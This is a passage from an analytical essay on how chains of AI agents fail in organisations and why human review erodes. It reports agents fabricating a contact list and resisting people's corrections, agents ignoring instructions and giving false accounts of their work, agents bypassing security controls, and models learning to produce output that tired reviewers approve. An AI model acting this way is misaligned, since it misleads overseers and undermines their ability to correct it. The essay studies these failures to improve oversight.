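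All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, despite repeated corrections from people. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 eventually included some media outlets. The event was held in a park, and 23 people came.

The accounts differ on how the search ended. The organisers write that the agents finally gave up and recognised that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in after each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search. The difference matters because only the organisers' version shows a group of agents recovering from a false belief. The organisers were closer to the events, but their post is a light-hearted summary and doesn't explain how the agents realised the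 list didn't exist.

The organisers suspect that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and save them to memory as facts. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, explains in the essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* why such entries are hard to remove. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. This process can keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it. In what may be a separate incident, agents spent a day looking for an invented document and interpreted people's corrections as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed.

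Reid and colleagues use the list as an example of shared-understanding drift, in which agents that work in a common environment adapt to one another until their shared facts or terms no longer match reality. Each agent may still reason correctly from the information it has. In the claims chain, agents might keep shared notes on what counts as a "minor injury", and the meaning might widen a little with each new case. Suggested remedies include regularly checking shared facts against an outside source and defining important terms in every agent's instructions.

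By their own definition, however, drift has no initial error, and this case began with one when o3 invented the contact list. Without the list, there would have been nothing to search for. Sonnet's empty file was a second mistake. The case is good evidence that a group can hold on to an error for days, but it doesn't show that a group can fail without one.

Two other cases that Kozobarich describes come closer to failure without a faulty step. When the Village agents discussed how to use a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and it collapsed because it had grown too complex. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents writing a constitution expanded it from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and spent more time debating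 procedure than making policy. Each addition made some sense given what was already there, and nobody could identify the sentence that made the constitution too long. We can't infer from these anecdotes how often such failures happen in ordinary office work.

### A deduction nobody authorised

Diffuse causation, harm from many individually reasonable actions with no decisive step, is easier to examine in a case where every rule is known. Suppose many repair invoices don't give the age of the damaged part. For these claims, the manager has approved a standard wear deduction of $200, to be adjusted as prices change. The agents in the claims chain follow these rules:

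1. If the invoice doesn't give the part's age, the extraction agent writes "unknown".
2. For parts of unknown age, the policy lookup agent supplies the previous month's average wear deduction. In the first month it uses the approved $200.
3. The assessment agent subtracts the excess and the wear deduction, then rounds the payment down to a multiple of $10, as company policy allows.
4. The payment letter agent records how the insurer arrived at the payment. The form has fields only for the excess and for wear, and the figures must add up.

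Rounding down costs customers about $5 on average. Since the form has no field for rounding, the letter agent records the $5 as wear. The average recorded deduction for the first month is therefore $205, which becomes the starting point for the second. The amount the lookup agent supplies rises by about $5 a month, from about $200 in the first month to $245 in the tenth.

The customer with the $1,900 invoice makes a claim in that month. Subtracting the $500 excess and $245 for wear leaves $1,155, which the assessment agent rounds down to $1,150. The letter gives the deduction for wear as $250. The arithmetic is correct, every agent has followed its rule, and a complete trace of the claim contains no error. Yet the insurer is now deducting about $45 more than the approved figure and the permitted rounding allow, though nobody decided that it should. If 400 claims a day involve parts of unknown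 age, customers lose about $18,000 a day.

Looking for the decisive error doesn't help. If the assessment agent had not rounded this payment, the customer would have received $5 more, not $45. If it had not rounded one of the previous month's 12,000 similar payments, the average would have changed by less than a tenth of a cent. The lookup agent could have restored the $200 only by breaking its rule.

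The insurer can still stop the increase by giving rounding its own field, and a graph of the average deduction would reveal the problem within a few months. Someone connected these rules without considering their combined effect, so people are still responsible even though no agent was faulty. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

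Conventional software with the same four rules would produce the same increase, so the example doesn't prove that language models are especially dangerous. Such a loop is easier to find in code, though, because the rules stay as the programmer wrote them. Agents interpret instructions written in ordinary language and may settle on a shared interpretation that nobody intended.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record might show 47 approvals without showing where they lead. This describes the wear deduction well, but Huang's own examples are less convincing. One is a single coding agent that deleted a company's records, which was plainly a faulty step.

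### What Perrow would predict

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the classic account of accidents that arise from a system's structure. It was prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow described systems with complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. He also described tightly coupled systems, in which one event follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. He argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

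On this theory, the claims chain as drawn should have few such accidents, because work moves in one direction and the insurer can hold a letter for a day without much harm. The danger would grow if the insurer added shared memory, let agents start sub-agents, and paid claims instantly. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways to fail. If the insurer added another checking agent after every mistake, the chain might become harder to understand without becoming safer.

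The wear deduction doesn't fit Perrow's theory well. The accidents he describes begin with several small failures that combine unexpectedly, often within minutes, whereas the deduction grew over months without any component failing. The search for the contact list was also slow, and people had plenty of time to intervene. Loose coupling gives people time, but they also have to know that something is wrong, and the agents have to accept the correction.

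A chain of agents also differs from a nuclear plant in ways that should make it safer. The insurer can rerun old claims in a copy of the system and correct most wrong payments. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents started from one specification can all repeat the same flaw, unlike people who think independently. Perrow also offered no numerical measure of complexity or coupling, so an insurer can't use his theory to work out how many agents are too many.

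Cemri, Pan and colleagues cite Perrow to argue that organisations of capable individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. They also cite research on high-reliability organisations to argue that good design can prevent such failures. Organisational scholars have often treated these as competing views, because Perrow doubted that good management could remove the danger from systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. The modest gains from reorganising ChatDev are not enough to show which view is right.

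### What Leveson would look for

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, even if every component works as specified.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements, so the fault was in how the legs and the software worked together.

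Leveson says that whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of the process. The claims manager had the authority to change the wear deduction, but she believed it was still about $200, and nothing on her dashboard suggested otherwise. No agent had the task of keeping the average near the approved figure. Under Leveson's approach, the insurer would write down that requirement, make someone responsible for it, and give that person the average each month.

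It also predicts that chains will fail when an agent acts on outdated or mistaken information about what the others are doing. This matches what Shekkizhar and colleagues saw with recent models. Lead agents routinely submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, more often in larger teams. In other cases, two agents agreed on a fact in conversation and then filed records that contradicted each other.

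The analogy is also limited because engineers can specify what a lander's software should do for each signal, while an agent's picture of its situation is text that may differ between runs. Reid and colleagues observe that risk assessors now have to approve general-purpose agents whose possible activities nobody can list in advance. An insurer can still set limits on outcomes, such as the average deduction or the share of claims refused, without listing every action that might affect them. This makes Leveson's approach more useful to the claims manager than Perrow's, although it protects her only against outcomes that someone thought to limit.

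### Why testing each agent is not enough

Suppose the insurer tests each of its agents on 10,000 claims, and every agent follows its rule every time. The wear deduction will still rise by about $5 a month. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they check each agent separately and the problem lies in the connection between the rules.

Tests of single agents also use inputs that the tester chose. In operation, an agent receives whatever the others produce, including entries they have saved to shared memory. A test of Sonnet alone probably wouldn't have included another agent asking for a list that didn't exist, followed by two others treating the empty file as real. Testing agents one by one is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of initial errors that can spread, but it can't certify that the chain as a whole will work.

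Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a closed environment where the agents interact over many rounds. Testers would start with few agents and a limited set of actions, then make the setting gradually more realistic. They would also introduce faults, such as an unavailable sub-agent, a delayed reply or two tools that contradict each other, and observe whether the chain contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers.

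Such tests require many runs. If each of the five agents can be working normally, slow, wrong or unavailable, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. One successful run of each proves little, because agents behave differently from run to run. To show with 95 percent confidence that a combination fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 runs without a failure, or more than 300,000 runs for all the combinations. They would therefore have to choose the most plausible or dangerous combinations to test.

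A test can also be too short to reveal the failure. A realistic one-month simulation of the claims chain would show an average deduction of $205, and the chain would probably pass. To catch the problem, testers would have to simulate many months or already know that the monthly average feeds back into the next month's payments. The real chain also changes after the test, whenever the insurer adds an agent or the supplier updates a model.

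A good overall result can also hide problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run at three levels: what happened in the software environment, whether the finished work was correct, and how each agent behaved towards the others. An agent could deliver correct work while disclosing confidential information. The insurer would therefore have to examine the agents' conduct as well as the payments, and keep monitoring monthly averages after the chain goes live.

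## Why human reviewers come to accept the output

Software can't judge whether a wear deduction is fair, so the insurer may want a person to check every claim before the letter goes out. At ten minutes a claim, 2,000 claims take about 333 hours, or 42 reviewers working eight hours each. A single reviewer working eight hours would have about 14 seconds per claim, enough to skim the letter but not to open the invoice or look up the policy.

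Even with ten minutes, a reviewer can only compare the result with the documents. If each of the five agents adds 40,000 tokens of new text to its trace, one claim produces about 150,000 words, which would take around ten hours to read.

Reid and colleagues list several failure modes of multi-agent systems, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. A saturated review desk may look healthy from the outside, because the queue is empty by evening and the log shows that a person approved all 2,000 letters.

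### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to review when AI raises the volume of work. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

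The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
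| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. Those without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent of the total, roughly a ninefold increase in number. The number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Most of the additional pull requests went through without detailed review.

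A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may still have read it carefully. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reading each one carefully would have taken longer than before.

A study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who had merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old review caught little, and the company lost nothing by skipping it. However, a defect has to be noticed before anyone can reverse or fix it, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer defects. These measures also don't cover incidents or code that will be hard to maintain.

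AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, they also drew about 9 percent more comments than those changes and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merge. If reviewers had simply trusted AI too much, we would expect them to have reviewed AI-written changes less closely. This suggests that the reviewers were short of time, although AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

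This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and managers who pushed their use. The review figures are a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed a steady 80 percent or so of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 percent. This group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these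 contributors are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### When skipping a check is rational

A reviewer who approves a claim without looking may be careless, but may also be right that looking isn't worth the cost. Checking a claim pays if

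error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

In the earlier example, 2.9 percent of claims were still wrong after one automated checker. Suppose a human reviewer notices half of these, and a wrong claim costs $400 on average. Each check then saves an average of 0.029 × 0.5 × $400, or $5.80, but takes ten minutes, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. The insurer would spend $20,000 a day checking every claim and save $11,600.

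At the same rates, a check breaks even when the loss is about $690, so larger claims are worth checking. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If it underpays a customer by $400, the customer bears the loss, so an insurer that counts only its own money would value catching that error at zero or less.

The formula treats errors as unrelated, but agents that work from the same instructions can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a single flaw causes all the wrong claims, and the insurer checks a random sample of 200 claims a day for $2,000. Each sampled claim has a 1.45 percent chance of being wrong and being caught by the reviewer. The chance of catching at least one wrong claim in a day is 1 − 0.9855²⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The flaw costs $23,200 a day, so finding it on the first day would pay for more than eleven such samples.

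This works only if someone asks why the claim was wrong. A reviewer who only corrects the sum saves $400, and at that rate the sample saves an average of $1,160, less than it costs. It also works less well if the day's 58 wrong claims have 58 different causes, because fixing one cause leaves the other 57.

### Why finding fewer errors can be bad news

Both calculations depend on the detection rate, but the claims manager's dashboard shows only the errors that reviewers report. If the reviewers get tired and their detection rate falls from 50 to 20 percent, the reported error rate drops from 1.45 to 0.58 percent, while the true rate stays at 2.9 percent.

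| | Reviewers notice half | Reviewers notice a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Visible error rate | 1.45% | 0.58% |
| Chance that a sample of 200 reveals at least one error | 95% | 69% |

The manager sees 60 percent fewer errors and may conclude that the agents have improved. If she takes 0.58 percent as the true error rate and still assumes that reviewers catch half the errors, she will value each check at $1.16. She then appears to have a strong case for cutting the review team.

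A manager can also make the opposite mistake. If a new reviewer is unusually careful, the visible error rate rises and the agents seem to have got worse. To tell a change in the agents from a change in the reviewers, the manager has to measure directly how well reviewers detect errors, for example with known mistakes planted in the work (seeded errors).

### Approval by habit

Some reviewers who have enough time still accept wrong answers. Automation bias is one reason, and Mitchell and colleagues describe others. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. People who have to approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

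The insurer's reviewers are exposed to all of these. They see the $1,150 before they work out their own figure, and nearly everything they approve is correct. A reviewer who checks 48 claims a day will get one or two wrong ones and, at a detection rate of 50 percent, will catch about two errors every three days.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. These rates alone prove little about approval fatigue, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9 percent of them.

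Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

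The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been hastier from the start.

The company also had a commercial interest in the result, which supports its decision to replace most prompts with "auto mode". In this mode, a classifier model judges whether the agent's actions are dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89 percent).

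The classifier missed the other 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5 percent, well below the 13.6 percent they caught overall. People may also have found these commands harder to recognise, though the numbers are small. Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 89.6 percent of all the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

In the earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious about replacing people. An earlier version of the classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

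Many users had already stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026, 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

### Reading the plan instead of the work

People do push back when they think their attention matters. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan covers the whole task and usually comes before the agent has done much work, so correcting a misunderstanding at that stage means little has to be redone.

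*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that many developers put most of their supervisory effort into the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. They had agents question them about missing details, and they listed what the program should not do as well as what it should. One described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers set limits before a task, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the code afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the developers had split the work into small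 tasks, which agents finished quickly.

When reviewing the finished code, several developers assumed the agent had done what the plan said, and judged the code by how good the plan looked. Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The developers had practical reasons for taking shortcuts. They found it slow to read code they hadn't written. After asking for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. They also reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

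Seventeen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and the tools have changed since 2025. But the interviewees were frequent users at well-resourced companies, who probably understand the limits of agents better than most people. If they rely on the plan, a claims department is likely to do the same. The claims manager had already made this mistake when she assumed that the chain was still deducting the $200 she had approved for wear.

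### The failures people expect to miss

A plan is a poor guide to the work if the agent departs from it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws user complaints about agents from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in ways its user didn't expect. Those posts contained 6,623 failures, of which 11.5 percent were departures from an agreed or expected course.

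The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, a taxonomy they called MANDATE. The largest category, at 15.4 percent, was continuing to run without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13 percent, and giving a false account of the work done made up 10.3 percent.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories, said whether they had experienced such a failure, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories that participants rated as more serious on average tended to be rated as harder to notice. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Participants rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious failures.

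If these ratings are accurate, reviewers will tend to catch trivial failures and miss harmful ones. But the ratings are only expectations. Nobody tested what the participants would notice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

Part of the correlation may also come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible. Most ratings of the less common failures came from people who hadn't experienced them, which would make those failures look both more serious and harder to notice.

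The survey can't distinguish rare failures from hidden ones either. Fifteen of the 17 people who rated the category had seen an agent give in to a user against the evidence, but only 1 of 14 had experienced an exposure of private information. Users can see in the conversation when an agent agrees too readily, but an agent can send data to the wrong place without any visible sign. Some of the other 13 may have had private information exposed without finding out.

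The Reddit posts also have limits, because people post about frustrating or unusual experiences and most of the communities were about coding or running language models. In a check against human labels, the language model's classifications were usually correct, but the model missed about a third of the failures. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it. The posts are therefore good evidence of which failures exist, but not of how common they are.

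Before they saw any scenarios, the survey's participants had to describe an agent's failure from their own experience. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants recalled failures in all 23. For example, 13 of 16 had met an agent that flattered or apologised too much, though nobody had mentioned this before. A claims manager who asks her reviewers what goes wrong, without giving examples, will probably hear about only a few memorable cases.

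### Whether overseeing agents wears people out

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The central one, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, is that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

The same could happen in a claims department. An assessor who used to settle thirty claims a day knew what a new bumper should cost. After a few years of approving letters, that assessor may be less sure, and colleagues who joined after the chain was introduced may never have learned. Yet the cases that the agents can't handle go to these people.

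Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve work quickly, and if developers treat these approvals as a sign of success in training, models can learn to produce output that tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

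Some links in this argument have much better support than others.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens the skills that reviewers need | Studies of sustained AI use, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model | Measured, but largely in people using AI to do a task |
| Repeated approvals reduce attention | Anthropic's test, in which refusals fell from about 17 to 5 percent | Measured by a company with an interest in the result |
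| Developers use people's approval to train or evaluate models | Training on human ratings is common, and developers often track how users respond to agents | Established practice |
| Training on approval favours output that discourages scrutiny | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them | Measured for chatbots, conjecture for agents |
| This output makes later reviews worse and closes the loop | People take fluent text and citations as signs of accuracy | Conjecture |

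The first two links describe different problems, fatigue and loss of skill. Fatigue can set in within a single session, and a reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, whereas an assessor who has forgotten how to price a repair needs practice. Anthropic's test is evidence only of fatigue. The essay study comes closer to showing a loss of skill, but writing with a language model's help differs from supervising an agent. "Oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore a plausible extension of the evidence, but nobody has shown it directly in people who oversee agents.

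Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". They mention that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and see this as one more reason to doubt that human feedback can correct the problem. But training on feedback from models would also weaken the loop, because tired people's approvals would have less influence on the next model.

An organisation could create a smaller feedback loop without training a model. Suppose the insurer rewrites the letter agent's instructions whenever reviewers query a letter, and keeps the wording that produces letters they don't query. Over time it will end up with letters that reviewers accept but that may still be wrong.

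### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which requires following a plan with many steps as the agent carries it out. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them.

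The objection has more support than this reply suggests. Developers have moved much of their effort to the planning stage, where corrections take the least work. People also seem to learn practical lessons from failures. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, those who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's instructions or checking its work by hand, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested changing its permissions.

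Some adaptations make review worse. A user may adapt to permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again", and the reviewers studied by He and colleagues adapted to a doubled workload by approving more changes without comment. The company in that study kept up by having work bypass human reviewers, not by making them faster.

People also need to find out when they have been wrong. A programmer whose program crashes the next morning has a reason to read code more carefully in future. Claims reviewers get this feedback mostly about underpayments, because few customers complain about receiving too much. With experience, they may get better at spotting underpayments while continuing to approve overpayments.

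## Why organisations leave the gap open

A claims reviewer with 14 seconds per letter works within other people's decisions about how many reviewers to hire, what the dashboard counts and which team looks after the agents. Those decisions can leave an organisation blind even if every reviewer is careful, though most of the decisions seem sensible to the people making them.

### Agents that nobody has listed

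Companies usually keep lists of their servers, software and employee accounts, but agents fit none of these lists well. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who founded a company that sells AI governance software, explains why. An agent that runs as a scheduled function on someone else's platform has no network address, so it doesn't appear among the servers. One piece of bought software may contain ten agents but count as a single application. Many agents also use an employee's credentials, and the login system doesn't show that software is using them 200 times an hour.

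Baum also describes how such agents arise. Developers build agents for their own work, then change jobs and forget to turn them off. Departments connect agents to outside tools, and sometimes to systems that another department governs. Suppliers add agents to software the company already uses, and often switch them on by default. These agents can stay off an inventory without anyone meaning to hide them, because the inventory depends on reports from people who have little to gain by making them.

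*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises responses from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Although 98 percent said their company had a formal AI governance policy, 26 percent said the company couldn't detect unauthorised agents in its systems. The true share may well be higher, since executives who believe their company can detect such agents could be wrong. EY sells advice on this subject, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

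Automatic records don't rely on executives' beliefs, which can be mistaken. *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) reports data that the security vendor Reco collected from 62 enterprises, where 80 percent of AI tools ran without IT oversight. But this figure covers AI tools in general, and a tool that IT doesn't oversee may still have a responsible owner elsewhere.

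Organisations also lose track of agents they once knew about. A survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA, described in Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, found that companies had paused or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots. Many of these agents had access to real systems, and nobody had removed their credentials. Shutting an agent down properly takes work, and a cancelled project has no budget for it. If credentials expired unless a named owner renewed them, a forgotten agent would lose its access.

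### Monitoring that falls between teams

An organisation can list an agent and still have nobody monitoring it. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports on Splunk's 2026 survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. Thirty-eight percent said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI, and 42 percent said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

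Naming an owner solves the first problem, but can create the second if the owner isn't the person who needs the information. At the insurer, the IT department can see that every call succeeded, and the data team knows which model each agent uses. The claims department knows what a fair wear deduction looks like but can't read the traces. Each team can truthfully say that its own part is working while the average deduction rises.

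The respondents may also overrate what their monitoring can do. According to Palmer, 58 percent said their organisation could effectively monitor for hallucinations. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56 percent in the same survey couldn't measure the quality of agents' output. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 14 percent said they could monitor effectively for hallucinations but couldn't measure output quality.

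*State of Observability 2026* (Splunk, 2026) presents monitoring as the way to make unpredictable agents predictable again, but Splunk sells monitoring software. A separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne gives a similar picture, with 37 percent saying AI had caused confusion about who owned a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). This survey may not be independent either, because Vanson Bourne runs surveys for clients and the article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy.

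ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey in which Salt Labs, part of another security vendor, questioned more than 380 security and technology professionals. Only 12.5 percent could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Seventy-seven percent said their agents linked actions across other agents, tools and software interfaces in sequences that no single team had designed. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate. Both findings can be true, because agents can become linked without anyone designing the link, and the survey question also covers a single agent that uses several tools.

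The best independent evidence comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which examined AI use at a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. Some were trialling or introducing AI to sort insurance claims. APRA found weak monitoring after deployment, and gaps in how institutions managed changes and retired old systems. They had not yet adapted their identity and access management to AI agents. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, especially where it acted autonomously, and boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries.

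APRA's findings can't confirm the survey figures, because APRA doesn't report the number or percentage of institutions with each weakness. They do confirm that companies selling monitoring software didn't invent the problem. APRA also criticised one-off and sample-based checks as unsuitable for systems that change over time. An annual audit of fifty claims would miss most of the rise in a deduction, but assessors who rework a random sample every week should see the trend.

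### What managers get credit for

Suppose the insurer judges the claims manager by the number of claims closed, the cost per claim and the reported error rate. Checking the daily sample of 200 claims costs $2,000, which adds $1 to the cost of each claim handled. The errors that slip through cost about $11.60 per claim handled, but this loss doesn't appear in her figures unless somebody finds the errors. Paying for the sample would therefore make her look worse to the insurer, because both her costs and her reported error rate would go up.

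The productivity target at the company He and colleagues studied also left out review. Engineers could meet it by merging more code, whether or not anyone had read that code closely.

Deadlines have a similar effect. Neely reports that 47 percent of the companies piloting or deploying agents in EY's survey had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deadline. That would be about 86 companies, so even with a random sample the true share could be seven points higher or lower. The figure also doesn't distinguish companies that did this once from those that do it regularly.

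EY's survey also suggests why a manager might want to avoid a review. Of the companies that put deployments through formal assurance, 92 percent found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, but if the figure is anywhere near right, a manager with a deadline can expect a review to cause a delay. Without the review, the problem might appear months later and affect someone else's budget.

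### When the people who knew the work have gone

The insurer would need about 67 assessors, each settling thirty claims a day, to settle 2,000 claims a day by hand. Suppose it introduces the chain and keeps five of them to rework the daily sample. If 15 percent of the experienced assessors leave each year and their replacements have never settled a claim themselves, only about two of the original five (44 percent) will remain after five years.

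By then the manager would find it hard to switch off the chain, because 2,000 claims would arrive the next day and her staff could settle at most 150. She would have to be very sure that something was wrong, but she now has few people who could tell her. APRA expects institutions to have credible fallback processes where AI supports critical operations. For the insurer, this probably means that more assessors must stay in practice than the sample requires.

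There is little evidence on how many companies have already reached this point. The skills that APRA found missing in audit teams were technical, so its finding doesn't show whether claims departments have forgotten how to settle claims. Reviewers can also lose their skills while still in their jobs, but an organisation loses the knowledge faster if it dismisses the people who have it.

### What scientists needed to catch an agent's mistakes

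Checking was difficult but possible in a laboratory that still had such people. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agent without watching it work, then examines the results and traces.

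One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The team had to examine the procedure to see that the agent had used one fly to represent all the others. If three flies move at 10, 20 and 30 millimetres per second, the average is 20, and an agent that measured only the second fly would give the same answer. The method would fail if the chosen fly were much slower or faster than average.

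In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. This quick check works because Ryo knows how a fly walks, but it can miss a subtler error he also described. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible.

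The team also debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions gave the agent more support, but the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more because they used more tokens. An insurer can freely give the agent the solution, but it needs someone who knows the method well enough to write it down.

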